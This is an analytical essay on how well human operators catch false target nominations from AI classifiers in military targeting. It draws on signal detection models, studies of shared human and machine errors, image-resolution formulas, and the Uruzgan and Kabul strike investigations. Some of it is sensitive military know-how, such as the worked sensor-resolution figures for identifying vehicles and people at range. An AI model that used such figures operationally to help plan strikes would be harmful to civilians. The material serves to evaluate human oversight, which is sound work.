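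Given how the example weighs false approvals against missed targets, this operator does best with a catch rate of 21% for false nominations. Catching more would mean missing too many real targets. A crew defending against missiles may weigh the two errors this way, but someone approving an air strike in a town should treat a false approval as worse than a missed target. The table keeps the device and operator the same and changes only the relative weight of the two errors.

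| Cost of a false approval, relative to losing a target | Best criterion after a nomination | Catch rate | Wrongful rejection rate | System misidentification rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | −1.32 | 21% | 3% | 31% |
| Equal | −0.63 | 45% | 13% | 25% |
| Twice | 0.07 | 71% | 33% | 19% |
| Ten times | 1.67 | 99% | 88% | 6% |

The operator's d′ is 1 in every row. At the bottom of the table, the operator achieves an almost perfect catch rate by rejecting most of the real targets. A catch rate from a trial is a good guide to combat only if operators weigh the two errors the same way in both.

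The best catch rate also falls as the classifier improves. An operator with a d′ of 2 who treats both errors as equally serious should catch 46% of false nominations when 90% of nominations are correct, but only 17% when 98% are. The operator's review cuts the system rate from 10% to just under 6% with the weaker classifier, and from 2% to 1.7% with the better one. An assessor who measured the catch rate with an early version of a classifier and applied it to an improved version would overstate the operator's contribution, even if the operator were just as careful as before.

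### Too much trust and too little

Meyer and Kuchar measure a person's trust in the device by the gap between the criterion the person uses after the device says yes and the one used after it says no, compared with the best gap. A person who leaves no gap is ignoring the device, and the pair performs like the person alone. As the gap grows far beyond the best value, the pair comes to perform like the device alone.

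The effect of misplaced trust depends on whether the person or the device is better. If the device has half the person's sensitivity, trusting it too much can make the pair worse than the person alone. If it has three times the person's sensitivity, trusting it too little makes the pair worse than the device alone. When the two are equally good, either mistake loses only the modest gain from combining them.

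These losses are for detection as a whole. The two mistakes have opposite effects on the system misidentification rate, which is 31% in the worked example when the operator weights the device correctly. An operator who approves everything leaves the rate at 35%. An operator who ignores the software's nomination and keeps the unaided criterion of −0.69 catches 42% of false nominations and lowers the rate to 26%, but also rejects 12% of the real targets.

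In experiments, people usually move their criterion less than they should, a tendency psychologists call "sluggish beta". Meyer and Kuchar review studies that found it in industrial inspection, dental X-ray reading and military target detection. People gave too little weight to valid aids and too much to worthless ones.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion. It analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on subjects ranging from skin cancer to fake hotel reviews. People adopted the AI's answer in 34% of cases where it disagreed with them and was right, and kept their own correct answer in 80% of cases where it disagreed and was wrong.

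That 80% leaves out the cases in which people had made the same mistake as the AI, so it is not a catch rate. The AI was wrong in about 23% of all cases, and in about 13% of all cases it was wrong and people initially disagreed with it. If those averages can be combined, people rejected roughly 45% of the AI's wrong answers.

Berger and colleagues propose that the person and the AI judge separately and that a second person settle any disagreement. This was more accurate overall than giving people the AI's advice, but about 12 percentage points less accurate when the AI was wrong. An army mainly worried about false approvals would want to know the second result before adopting the arrangement.

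The closest of these experiments to targeting had 120 observers search computer-generated outdoor scenes for people carrying weapons (Deza, Surana and Eckstein, 2019, *Assessment of Faster R-CNN in Man-Machine collaborative search*). Some had help from a neural network with a d′ of 2.78. Observers who had found fewer targets than the network averaged a d′ of 2.42 alone and 2.62 with its help, so they would have done better to copy its answers. Those who had found more averaged 2.84 alone and 3.13 with help.

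The maximum d′ under Meyer and Kuchar's formula is about 3.4 for the weaker group and 3.7 for the stronger one. Even the small gains are uncertain, since a direct comparison of separate groups with and without the network found no significant difference in d′. The shortfall could come from poor weighting or from errors that the observers and the network had in common.

### Which assumptions a targeting operator breaks

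The most doubtful assumption is that the person's evidence is independent of the device's for any given type of object. A tank crew that checks a nomination on the same infrared image the classifier analysed does not have independent evidence. The Patriot crew that treated the Tornado's missing IFF reply as separate evidence did not have it either. Meyer and Kuchar acknowledge that shared information is common and that their maxima are probably too high as a result.

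The experiments above contradict the assumption that people weight the device's output optimally. To do so, a targeting operator would also need to know how often the device is right under current conditions, which may differ from test conditions.

The model also assumes that both curves are normal with the same spread, and that an alert does not change them. Camouflage, damage and decoys could easily make one curve wider than the other, though this matters less for a rough estimate. In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026), a signal detection model predicted the accuracy of human-AI teams on two sets of everyday images with an average error of 2 to 3 percentage points. One experiment that Meyer and Kuchar cite suggests that an alert may change sensitivity, perhaps because people look more carefully after it. A targeting operator with time to look might therefore do better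 than the model predicts, but this may not hold for an operator with a queue of nominations.

The model requires each kind of error to be equally bad for the operator and the organisation, whatever the device's output. But an operator who overrules the machine and rejects a real attack may expect more blame than for missing an attack the machine also missed. That would be a reason to approve nominations on weak evidence. Finally, the model treats events as independent over time, whereas the crews who shot down the F/A-18 received two reports of the same supposed missile within seconds.

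### How much of the outcome the operator determines

Combined sensitivity measures how good the pair's decisions are. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, ask instead how much of the outcome depends on the human. Their measure uses entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. For an event with two possible outcomes, entropy is 0 when the outcome is always the same and 1 when both are equally likely. They define

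responsibility = *H*(*Z*|*Y*) / *H*(*Z*)

where *Z* is whether the weapon engages an object, *Y* is the device's classification, *H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty about the engagement and *H*(*Z*|*Y*) is what remains of it once the classification is known. At 0, the device's output settles the matter. At 1, the output has no bearing on what happens. The measure concerns causal influence and does not settle legal or moral blame.

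Douer and Meyer apply the model to a weapon that cannot engage without an operator's authorisation. If the operator behaves as the theory recommends and weighs errors as the designers do, the operator's responsibility is below 20% once the device's d′ is more than double the operator's, and close to 0 once it is more than three times as high. A veto arrangement gives the same values, but only because the model leaves out time. If the operator and designers weigh the two errors very differently, the operator's responsibility is between 40% and 50%, even when the device's d′ is three times the operator's.

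In this model too, the human can engage an object that the device has classified as a non-target. Without that option, the human's responsibility in Meyer and Kuchar's example falls from about 68% to 27%, because the device's classification alone rules out engaging those objects.

Douer and Meyer (2019) compared these predictions with behaviour in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*. They had 60 students inspect imaginary factory products, each shown as a rectangle on a screen. Defective products tended to be taller. A red or green square showed a device's verdict. The experimenters set each student's sensitivity by varying how much the heights of defective and intact products overlapped, and every student worked with both a weak device and a strong one.

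| Student's d′ | Device's d′ | Predicted responsibility | Measured responsibility | Best possible combined d′ | Measured combined d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.6 |

Students with a d′ of 1 who used a strong device had almost four times the predicted influence, and student and device together had a d′ of 2.0, below the 2.3 of the device alone. The students overestimated their ability and overruled the device too often. A second experiment, with 30 other students, repeated this condition and measured a responsibility of 43%. It also tested an equally sensitive device set to flag 65% of the good products as defective. The students relied on this device much less, and their measured responsibility was 85%, against a predicted 73%.

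Predicted and measured responsibility had a correlation of 0.98 across the six conditions, so the model ranks arrangements well. Its individual predictions can still be far off. The largest gap between predicted and measured responsibility was 34 percentage points, and it occurred when a weak observer had a strong device. This combination will become more common as classifiers improve.

In the second experiment, the students' average criterion after a red square was about −1, while the best value was −1.95. Under the model, they overruled about 31% of the false red squares, whereas the best strategy would have overruled only 7%. They caught more of the false squares because they trusted the squares too little, but they also overruled about 7% of the correct ones instead of 1%. These students learned after every trial whether they had been right, which a targeting operator seldom does.

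High responsibility does not imply a high catch rate, because an operator who rejects nominations at random still has considerable influence on what the weapon engages. In a log that contains only nominations, the device's output is always "target", so knowing it removes no uncertainty, and the measure is 100% for any operator who has approved some nominations and rejected at least one. A meaningful value requires records of the objects the software passed over. A single past engagement provides no distribution from which to calculate entropy, and Douer and Meyer (2023) propose separate measures for that case in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*.

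## Errors that the operator and the classifier share

The classifier sometimes nominates a non-target, and the operator sometimes mistakes a non-target for a target. Multiplying the rates of these two errors gives the rate at which both occur together only if the operator does as well on the objects that fool the classifier as on all the others. Some objects, such as a truck half hidden under a net, are hard for both, so the product is too low.

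### Why multiplying the error rates fails

Suppose a test includes 10,000 non-targets, of which 80% are easy to recognise and 20% are ambiguous. The classifier and the operator both do worse on the ambiguous ones.

| | Easy | Ambiguous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-targets | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Share the classifier falsely nominates | 1% | 20% | 4.8% |
| False nominations | 80 | 400 | 480 |
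| Share the operator rejects | 95% | 40% | 49% of false nominations |
| False approvals | 4 | 240 | 244 |

An operator who judged all 10,000 non-targets would reject 84% of them, and a trial that tested the operator separately would measure that rate. But a confirming operator sees only what the classifier nominates, and five out of six false nominations are ambiguous, so the operator rejects only about 49% of false nominations. Multiplying the classifier's 4.8% false nomination rate by the operator's 16% error rate from the separate trial predicts 77 false approvals. The actual number is 244, about three times as many.

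The error also affects the system misidentification rate. If the classifier makes 900 correct and 100 false nominations, and operators wrongly reject 5% of the correct ones, the system rate is 1.8% when operators catch 84% of the false nominations and 5.6% when they catch 49%.

The operator in this example rejects 40% of the ambiguous objects whether or not the classifier has nominated them, and so never copies the classifier. The operator's and classifier's errors coincide because the classifier has picked out the ambiguous objects. Software engineers found a similar effect in the 1980s, when 27 independently written versions of a program failed together more often than they would have if their failures had been independent (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026, *Complementary Vulnerabilities*).

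Selection also limits what a better classifier can achieve. If developers eliminated all 80 easy false nominations, the classifier would make 17% fewer false nominations, but false approvals would fall only from 244 to 240, because the operator was already catching nearly all the easy ones. The catch rate would drop to 40% even though the operator had not changed.

### How to measure the overlap

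Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann introduced the usual measure, *error consistency*, in 2020. (Their paper, *Beyond Accuracy*, is not the 2025 one of that name cited earlier.) It compares two observers, human or machine, image by image. Let *o* be the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong. If observers with accuracies *a* and *b* made their errors independently, that share would be *e* = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). Error consistency is

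κ = (*o* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

A κ of 1 means that two observers are always right and wrong together, and 0 means that they agree no more often than chance predicts. In the main experiment, ten people saw images that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, and the person then chose one of 16 categories. Over 1,280 such images, κ averaged 0.33 between two people but only 0.07 between a person and ResNet-50, a standard neural network.

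A low κ does not guarantee a high catch rate. In the worked example κ is only 0.17, yet three times as many false nominations get through as would if the operator and the classifier made errors independently. If a classifier falsely nominates 1% of non-targets and the operator misjudges 16% of non-targets, including all those the classifier nominated, the catch rate is zero even though κ is only 0.10.

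*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) explains that a difference in accuracy between two observers limits how high κ can go. When their accuracies are equal, κ can be read as the share of answers that one copied from the other. The paper recommends at least 1,000 trials per observer and an accuracy of around 75%, not above 90%, because κ is unstable when errors are rare. A classifier accurate enough to be used in a weapon may well exceed 90%.

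A simpler approach is to count the joint errors. Amoei and colleagues propose that hospitals do this before adopting an AI diagnostic tool. Doctors record their diagnosis before seeing the model's, and evaluators sort the cases by whether the doctor, the model, both or neither was wrong. In the paper's invented example of 1,000 cases, doctors are wrong in 9.5%, the model in 7.5% and both in 1.5%, which is 2.1 times the rate expected if their errors were independent. On these figures, the doctors would catch 80% of the model's errors, rather than the 90.5% expected from their overall accuracy.

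Such an audit needs many cases. In the example, an operator and classifier pass only if the whole confidence interval for their joint errors lies below 1.2 times the level expected if their errors were independent. Even a pair whose errors were independent would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, measured how much people and machines overlap in the strength of their evidence for each label, rather than in which answers they get right or wrong. They distorted 1,200 photographs at four levels of noise to produce 4,800 images. In total, 145 people made 28,997 classifications and rated their confidence, and five types of neural network classified the same images. The model assumes that each person or machine has an internal score for every possible label, and it estimates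 the correlation ρ between the scores of any two of them after accounting for the true label. On the least noisy images, ρ was about 0.4 for a person and a machine, 0.7 for two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 for two machines.

The signal detection model described earlier can include this kind of correlation, ρ. If two detectors each have a d′ of 1 and combine their full scores, their joint d′ is √(2/(1 + ρ)). That is 1.41 when ρ is 0, 1.20 when it is 0.4 and 1.08 when it is 0.7. A correlation of 0.4 therefore removes just over half of the gain from adding the second detector.

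### Whether current models err more like people

Newer vision models may share more errors with people. Geirhos, Narayanappa and Mitzkus (2021) found in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* that models trained on ten to a thousand times as many images often had higher error consistency (κ) with people, though a substantial gap remained. In *LAION-C* (2025), which tested recent models on heavily distorted images, κ between people and models ranged from 0.15 to 0.45.

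In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) scored 45 models on 80 black silhouettes that ten people had classified in an earlier experiment. Thirty-four of the models were more accurate than the people. Of those, 30 had a lower κ with the group than two people typically had with each other, and the other four, all proprietary, matched or exceeded that level. In the 2020 study, models' errors were already more human-like on silhouettes than on other images, so the high κ values are not all due to better models. The values are also imprecise because they are based on only 80 images.

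*Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) asked people and four multimodal language models to tell real from synthetic images that might serve as legal evidence. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) had 416 people and two language models judge 3,957 items, mostly text. For example, they judged whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. The table compares the results. The measures differ, so values can be compared across a row but only loosely down a column.

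| Study | Measure | Person and machine | Two people | Two machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann | κ | 0.07 (ResNet-50) | 0.33 | 0.71 (one pair) |
| Steyvers and colleagues | ρ of internal scores | about 0.4 | about 0.7 | 0.65–0.75 |
| *LAION-C* | κ | 0.15–0.45 | – | – |
| Athreya and Malladi | κ | 0.54–0.59 for the strongest models | 0.49 | – |
| *Can You Trust What You See?* | correlation of correct answers | 0.26–0.34 | – | 0.66–0.84 |
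| Shi and colleagues | correlation of errors | 0.41 | – | 0.60 (one pair) |

In every study that compared the two, people's errors overlapped less with machines' errors than different machines' errors overlapped with each other. A human check is therefore likely to catch more of a classifier's errors than a second classifier of similar accuracy would. But nearly all the measured overlaps between people and machines are above zero, and overlap of this size can make the product of their error rates a badly wrong estimate of how often both err.

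Overlap also varies with the difficulty of the image. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, grouped distorted images by how much the distortion lowered people's accuracy. On moderately difficult images, several models chose the same wrong label as a person almost as often as another person did. Checking whether the labels match matters for targeting because κ counts any two wrong answers to the same image as a shared error. If the classifier calls a tractor a tank and the operator calls it a truck, both are wrong, but the operator will still reject the nomination.

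### Three causes of overlap and how to test for them

The operator and the classifier may make the same error because they see the same image. Distance, glare or an unusual angle can remove details that both need. To isolate this cause, testers could show false nominations, without the classifier's label, to two groups of operators. One group would see the classifier's image and the other a different view, perhaps from another sensor. The second view should be no clearer overall, so testers would need to choose views on which the two groups do equally well across all non-targets. If the second group catches more of the false nominations, the shared image was responsible for some of the errors that operators shared with the classifier.

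Such a test should give operators the same viewing time they have in operational use. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) reports that people who saw an image for only 40 milliseconds often failed on unusual poses, as neural networks do, though people and networks did not always fail on the same images. With unlimited time, people took an average of two seconds. An operator with several seconds per nomination may avoid errors that a hurried operator shares with the classifier.

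The operator and the classifier may also rely on the same background data. If an outdated record lists a building as a barracks, the software may nominate it, and an operator who consults the same record will find apparent confirmation. The strike on Minab in Iran, discussed later, may be an example. The Tornado's missing IFF reply is another example of shared data. Testers can isolate this cause by keeping the images the same and planting a false record in the software's data, the operator's data, or both. If operators catch fewer errors when both have the false record than when only the software has it, the shared data explains the difference.

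Shared data can also hide errors from the test. If the people who label the test images rely on the same outdated record as the classifier and the operator, they will also mark the building as a barracks, and the test will count the shared error as correct. The answer key needs to come from an independent source, such as a survey on the ground. A classifier trained on labels from military analysts could also learn the analysts' mistakes. Amoei and colleagues note a similar risk in medicine, where a model trained largely on human-written medical texts may learn the habits of thought that mislead doctors.

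The third cause is the classifier's label, which may lead an operator to misjudge an object they would otherwise have judged correctly. To isolate its effect, testers can randomly assign operators to judge the same false nominations with or without the label. Suppose the label in the worked example lowers the operator's rejection rate from 95% to 90% on easy objects and from 40% to 30% on ambiguous ones. The catch rate then falls from 49% to 40%. Testers who compared only this 40% with the operator's 84% on all non-targets would probably attribute the whole difference to automation bias, although most of it comes from selection.

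Shi and colleagues found a similar pattern. Without assistance, the majority answer of three people was correct on 62.5% of all items, but on only 36.7% of those that Anthropic's Sonnet model got wrong. Showing people three suggested answers from the model, in random order, lowered accuracy on the items it got wrong to 20.6%. When Google's Gemini instead divided the task into parts and filled in most of them, people's accuracy on the items Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%, but their overall accuracy rose by two percentage points.

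The study did not randomly assign people to these conditions, so the assistance may not explain the whole drop. Stronger evidence comes from a randomised trial cited by Amoei and colleagues, in which incorrect advice from a language model lowered doctors' accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points. The doctors had received 20 hours of training in using AI.

### When different errors help

People and machines sometimes fail on different objects. Steyvers and colleagues found some distorted images that at least four of five networks recognised but at most one of six people did, and others that all six people recognised but at most one network did. If an operator is especially good at recognising the objects that confuse the classifier, multiplying the two error rates overestimates how many false nominations get through. In the worked example, suppose the operator rejects 95% of the objects in the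 group that gives the classifier trouble and 81% of the rest. The rejection rate on all non-targets is still 84%, but the catch rate rises to 93%, and 35 false nominations get through instead of the predicted 77.

Even when an operator and a classifier make different errors, they can correct each other only if there is a way to decide which answer to accept. Steyvers and colleagues combined the answers statistically, using the machine's scores and the person's confidence ratings. A person paired with a machine could then be more accurate than either a pair of people or a pair of machines, but only when the person's and the machine's individual accuracies were fairly close.

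On Shi and colleagues' mostly text-based tasks, unaided people were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of items. Perfect selection between the two answers would have raised accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0%. The researchers tried 260 configurations that chose between the answers using measures such as confidence. Even with the best rule for each configuration, accuracy was on average 0.3 percentage points lower than that of the better source alone. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that people were right where the AI was wrong on 8.9% of items, and that combining their answers added 0.4 percentage points to the AI's accuracy.

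*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the largest review, is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes from studies published between January 2020 and June 2023, according to the abstract on The Living Library. On average, people working with AI did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. MIT Sloan, the researchers' business school, reports that combinations were most promising where people outperformed the AI and in tasks that involved creating content. A later meta-analysis of clinical work with language models, which Amoei and colleagues cite, also found that teams did not reliably beat the better of the two alone.

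*Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* explains that many individual studies report more favourable results because they compare people using AI with people working alone. If the AI is more accurate than the people, those who simply follow its advice will do better than those working alone.

The meta-analysis measures overall performance, so it does not settle whether a confirming operator reduces misidentification. An operator can lower the share of approved nominations that are false while still making the combination less accurate overall than the classifier alone. But the results are evidence against assuming that adding a person to an accurate classifier improves its decisions overall.

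### The missing measurement on military imagery

No public study appears to have measured how often operators and a classifier make errors on the same objects in military imagery. The closest experiment, by Deza and colleagues, used computer-generated scenes and did not separate shared errors from poor use of the network's advice.

The values from photographs and silhouettes are a weak substitute. Infrared and radar images contain different cues, trained operators may recognise vehicles that the public would not, and an enemy may use decoys designed to fool both people and machines. These differences could make the overlap between the operator's and the classifier's errors larger or smaller.

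A military test could measure the catch rate directly, without estimating κ or ρ. Testers could run the classifier on recorded imagery of known objects, collect its false nominations, mix them with correct ones and give them to operators to judge. With about 100 false nominations, each judged once, testers could estimate a catch rate near 50% to within roughly ten percentage points. At the error rates in the worked example, collecting that many would require running the classifier on about 2,000 non-targets.

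## What a confirming operator can see, and the Uruzgan and Kabul strikes

An operator who checks a nomination on a screen sees only the detail that the sensor recorded and the video link delivered. Since the 1950s, military engineers have used formulas to predict how much detail observers need to tell one object from another. In two American air strikes in Afghanistan, one by helicopters in Uruzgan in 2010 and one by a drone in Kabul in 2021, crews and analysts misinterpreted drone video. People, not software, nominated both targets, so automation bias cannot explain the mistakes.

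### The Johnson criteria and the metric that replaced them

In 1958 John Johnson, who worked on night vision equipment for the US Army, linked observers' success to the number of *cycles* across an object. A cycle is one dark bar and one light bar of the finest striped pattern the imaging system can resolve. *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria* (Sjaardema, Smith and Birch, 2015) reports that, to succeed half the time, a group of observers needed about 1 cycle to detect that something of military interest was there, 4 to recognise its class, such as a tank or a jeep, and 6.4 to identify which member of the class it was.

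Johnson counted cycles across the object's narrowest dimension. The Army's 1990 revision, called ACQUIRE, uses the square root of the object's visible area instead and lowers the thresholds to 0.75, 3 and 6 cycles. If *N* is the number of cycles across the object, *N*₅₀ is the threshold for the task and *r* is *N*/*N*₅₀, the probability of success is

*P* = *r*^*E* / (1 + *r*^*E*), where *E* = 2.7 + 0.7*r*

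*P* is the probability for an observer with unlimited time. Another term lowers the probability when time is short, so looking longer at the same image raises it toward *P* but never above it.

The Johnson criteria depend on the finest pattern a system can resolve and take no account of how clearly it shows coarser ones. Vollmerhausen, Jacobs and et al., in *New metric for predicting target acquisition performance*, call this a fundamental flaw that makes predictions for many modern imagers inaccurate. Their replacement, the Targeting Task Performance (TTP) metric, adds up how far the object's contrast exceeds the minimum visible contrast at every level of detail:

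*V* = (*a*/*R*) ∫ √(*C* / CTF(*ξ*)) d*ξ*

Here *a* is the square root of the object's area, *R* the distance, *C* the object's contrast with its background and CTF(*ξ*) the lowest contrast that the viewer can make out through the equipment at spatial frequency *ξ*. A curve like the earlier one then turns *V* into a probability. The threshold *V*₅₀ is roughly 2.7 times *N*₅₀, but for accurate predictions engineers have to measure it for each combination of system, scene and target. The worked example below uses ACQUIRE because it needs fewer inputs.

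Intelligence analysts developed a separate scale, the National Imagery Interpretability Rating Scale, which grades a whole image from 0 to 9 by what a trained analyst could make out in it. A video version rates footage the same way. A rating is convenient for describing a video feed, but it does not give the probability that an operator will identify a particular object.

All of these measures concern types of object. Leachtenauer, in *Resolution Requirements And The Johnson Criteria Revisited* (2003), defines the three Johnson tasks as telling that a target is a military vehicle, that it is a tank, personnel carrier or truck, and which model it is. An observer can succeed at the hardest task, naming the model of a pick-up truck, and still not know whether the people in it are fighters or a family.

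### From a sensor to a truck and a person

An infrared camera might have a sensor 640 pixels wide, with each pixel 10 micrometres wide, and a lens with a focal length of 250 millimetres. The width that one pixel covers equals the distance times the pixel width divided by the focal length. At 5 kilometres, each pixel covers 20 centimetres and the whole picture is 128 metres wide. These round numbers do not describe any particular drone.

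A cycle needs at least two pixels, one for each bar. The table assumes that the system achieves this ideal and that the observer has unlimited time.

| Object | Visible size | Pixels across √area | Cycles | Detect | Recognise | Identify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-up truck, from the side | 5 × 1.8 m | 15 | 7.5 | over 99% | 98% | 69% |
| Standing adult | 1.8 × 0.5 m | 4.7 | 2.4 | over 99% | 32% | 6% |
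| Child of about five | 1.1 × 0.35 m | 3.1 | 1.6 | 95% | 12% | 2% |

An operator looking at this picture would almost certainly see a truck with people around it and would usually name the type of truck, but would have little basis for describing the people. A rifle would be four or five pixels long and less than one pixel thick. The thresholds come mainly from vehicles, so the two lower rows are only a rough guide.

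Zooming in gives more pixels per object but shows less of the scene. For a 90% chance of identification, an object needs about 1.75 times the threshold number of cycles. The camera in the example could achieve this for the truck with a picture 91 metres wide. For the adult, it would have to narrow the picture to 29 metres, which could leave out the next vehicle in a convoy or a child running towards the first vehicle.

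### Other limits on the picture

An estimate based on pixel count alone is a best case, because blur reduces the number of cycles that a given number of pixels can carry. Engineers model video compression partly as blur. If blur and compression on the link halved the cycles in the example, the chance of identifying the truck would drop from 69% to 19%.

Contrast and clutter also affect what an observer can see. In one experiment that Sjaardema and colleagues cite, observers needed 0.5 cycles to detect a target half the time in an uncluttered scene and 2.5 in a cluttered one. Infrared removes clues such as paint colour, and a 2003 comparison put the threshold at 11.5 cycles in infrared and 7.5 in visible light. Viewing angle can make as much difference as resolution. In a 2001 study, the share of correct identifications of the same aircraft varied by as much as 60% between angles. An aircraft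 circling its target can therefore provide information that no single view does.

The formulas above leave out frame rate and delay. At five frames a second, a half-second gesture appears in two or three frames. If the video arrives two seconds late, a vehicle moving at 10 miles per hour is about 9 metres from where the operator sees it, and someone may have walked into the area since. These problems don't affect the identification of a parked truck, but they make it harder to tell whether a person is carrying something or who is standing nearby when the weapon is released.

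The models also predict the average performance of a group. In a 1969 test on letters and numbers, individual observers' scores ranged from 50% to 97%, so the catch rate measured in a trial could depend considerably on which operators took part.

### The Uruzgan convoy

On 21 February 2010, US helicopters attacked three vehicles carrying civilians in Uruzgan province. The attack killed up to 23 Afghans and injured 12, according to U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010). *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (Cloud, Moore and Welsh, 2011) reports that American forces had tracked the vehicles for more than four hours. A Predator drone crew in Nevada and video analysts in Florida, known as screeners, watched the drone's video. The commander of a special operations team on the ground near the village of Khod feared an attack.

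Major General Timothy McHale led the Army's investigation. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, an essay by the geographer Derek Gregory, quotes the investigation file and the crew's conversations minute by minute. The screeners saw the same video as the crew and sent the crew typed messages, but they could not speak to the team on the ground. The Predator pilot decided which of the screeners' observations to radio to that team.

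The crew inferred hostile intent before it could identify a weapon. In an extract from the transcript published by the anti-war campaigner David Swanson, the pilot asks whether a man is armed and two colleagues reply that they can't tell. About a minute later, the crew reports "definite tactical movement" over the radio.

At 5:36 a.m. the screeners reported at least one child near one of the vehicles, and two minutes later they reported two. The sensor operator, who controlled the camera, did not believe it. The pilot complained that the screeners were quicker to report children than rifles, and told the ground team there were two "possible children". The crew later said they were in their early teens, and then the pilot reported only one adolescent. At around 7:30 the screeners' own count was 21 men of military age, two possible children and no women, which missed the women in the convoy.

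The crew read other ambiguous details as signs of a threat. They took cold spots on the passengers' chests as signs of weapons under their clothes, and called a hot spot in the back of a truck "all their guns". When the passengers stopped for dawn prayers, the sensor operator took it as a sign they were Taliban. When the passengers got out without rifles, the crew assumed the rifles were still in the vehicles. Watching longer was unlikely to correct the crew's theory, because both seeing weapons and not seeing them seemed to support it.

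Reports of the threat also became more exaggerated as they passed between units. A helicopter crew that could not see the Predator video took off believing that 35 to 50 Taliban were advancing in trucks with heavy weapons. About an hour later, the ground team asked the Predator crew to look for a mortar or something similar, and the pilot answered that the crew had not seen one yet.

The best evidence against an attack was the vehicles' movement, which could be tracked without sharper video. According to one of McHale's investigators, the vehicles were about 5.5 kilometres from Khod when the Americans first saw them and 15 kilometres away when the helicopters struck. They had turned west after two F-15 jets flew over. The chief screener, following them on a digital map, wrote that they seemed to be leaving the area and were too far away to be outflanking the team. The crew replied that it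 was too soon to tell and never passed her assessment on.

At the special operations headquarters in Kandahar, a military lawyer saw nothing in the video that indicated hostile intent. Because the resolution was "fairly poor", he also reasoned that anyone the screeners could recognise as a child must be quite young. The headquarters decided to have helicopters stop and search the convoy, but the ground commander did not know about this plan and cleared the attack.

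Lawrence Journal-World's *U.S. drone crew blamed for deaths of Afghan civilians* reports that after the first salvo, the helicopter crews noticed brightly coloured clothing, which suggested that women were present, and stopped firing. McHale found that the Predator crew had "ignored or downplayed" contrary information, and that poorly functioning command posts had failed to give the ground commander the evidence that the vehicles were no threat. A better camera might have settled the disputes over children and weapons, but the map already showed the convoy's direction.

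### The white Corolla in Kabul

On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone strike in Kabul killed three men and seven children. The strike targeted a car that analysts believed was about to be used to attack the airport. Its driver, Zamarai Ahmadi, worked for an aid organisation.

Three days before the Kabul strike, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and scores of Afghans at the airport. *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* (Khan, 2023) reports that officials had intelligence that another attack would involve a white Toyota Corolla, and that analysts then saw one stop at what they believed was an Islamic State compound. The Intercept (2021) notes that Corollas are common in Afghanistan. Matching the warning was therefore weak evidence about any particular car, and the value of the stop as evidence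 depended on how likely the analysts were to be right about the compound.

Analysts followed the car for eight hours. The Intercept reports that the Air Force inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, suggested that actions such as picking up a laptop bag had added to the suspicion. His full report is classified, but a fact sheet, *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (U.S. Air Force Inspector General, 2021), gives its main findings. Said found that the people involved had misinterpreted the intelligence and the car's movements, and had misjudged who was in the target area. He attributed the deaths to execution errors, confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. He found no violation of the law of war, and stressed that the people involved had far less time than his investigators to assess the information.

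Drone operators spent much less time watching the courtyard where the missile would land, up to four or five minutes according to CNN's *US military admits it killed 10 civilians and targeted wrong vehicle*. Investigators later found evidence of a child in video from two minutes before launch, according to Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*. The Washington Times (2021) reports Said's view that analysts watching live could easily have missed the child.

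The sensor had thus recorded important evidence that nobody used in time. A resolution formula would not have predicted this failure, because it gives an observer's chance of making out an object when time is unlimited. The Kabul analysts had a few minutes to watch a moving picture, and they had a car to concentrate on. An assessor who found the child when replaying the recording could not conclude that the people on duty would probably have seen the child too.

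### What a trial has to reproduce

An operator who sees only the image the classifier used cannot recover detail that the sensor did not record. Enlarging the image doesn't help, and sharpening it may not either. Sjaardema and colleagues describe a 2008 study in which contrast enhancement did not significantly improve recognition, perhaps because the sensor had never resolved the critical features. The operator may still interpret the same pixels better than the software does, for instance by noticing that a supposed rocket launcher is lying among irrigation pipes. But if the classifier runs on the drone and analyses the image before compression, the operator sees less detail than the software did.

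A trial that shows operators better video than they would get in the field will therefore usually overstate their catch rate. Suppose an operator has a sensitivity (d′) of 2 with clean recordings and 1 with the field link. If the criterion is halfway between the peaks in both cases, the catch rate falls from 84% to 69%. A cautious operator could keep it at 84% on the field link, but only by wrongly rejecting 50% of real targets instead of 16%. Testers should record the video at the operator's display, after compression and with its normal frame rate and delay. They should also state how many pixels covered each object, so that nobody applies a result from 1 kilometre to an engagement at 5 kilometres.

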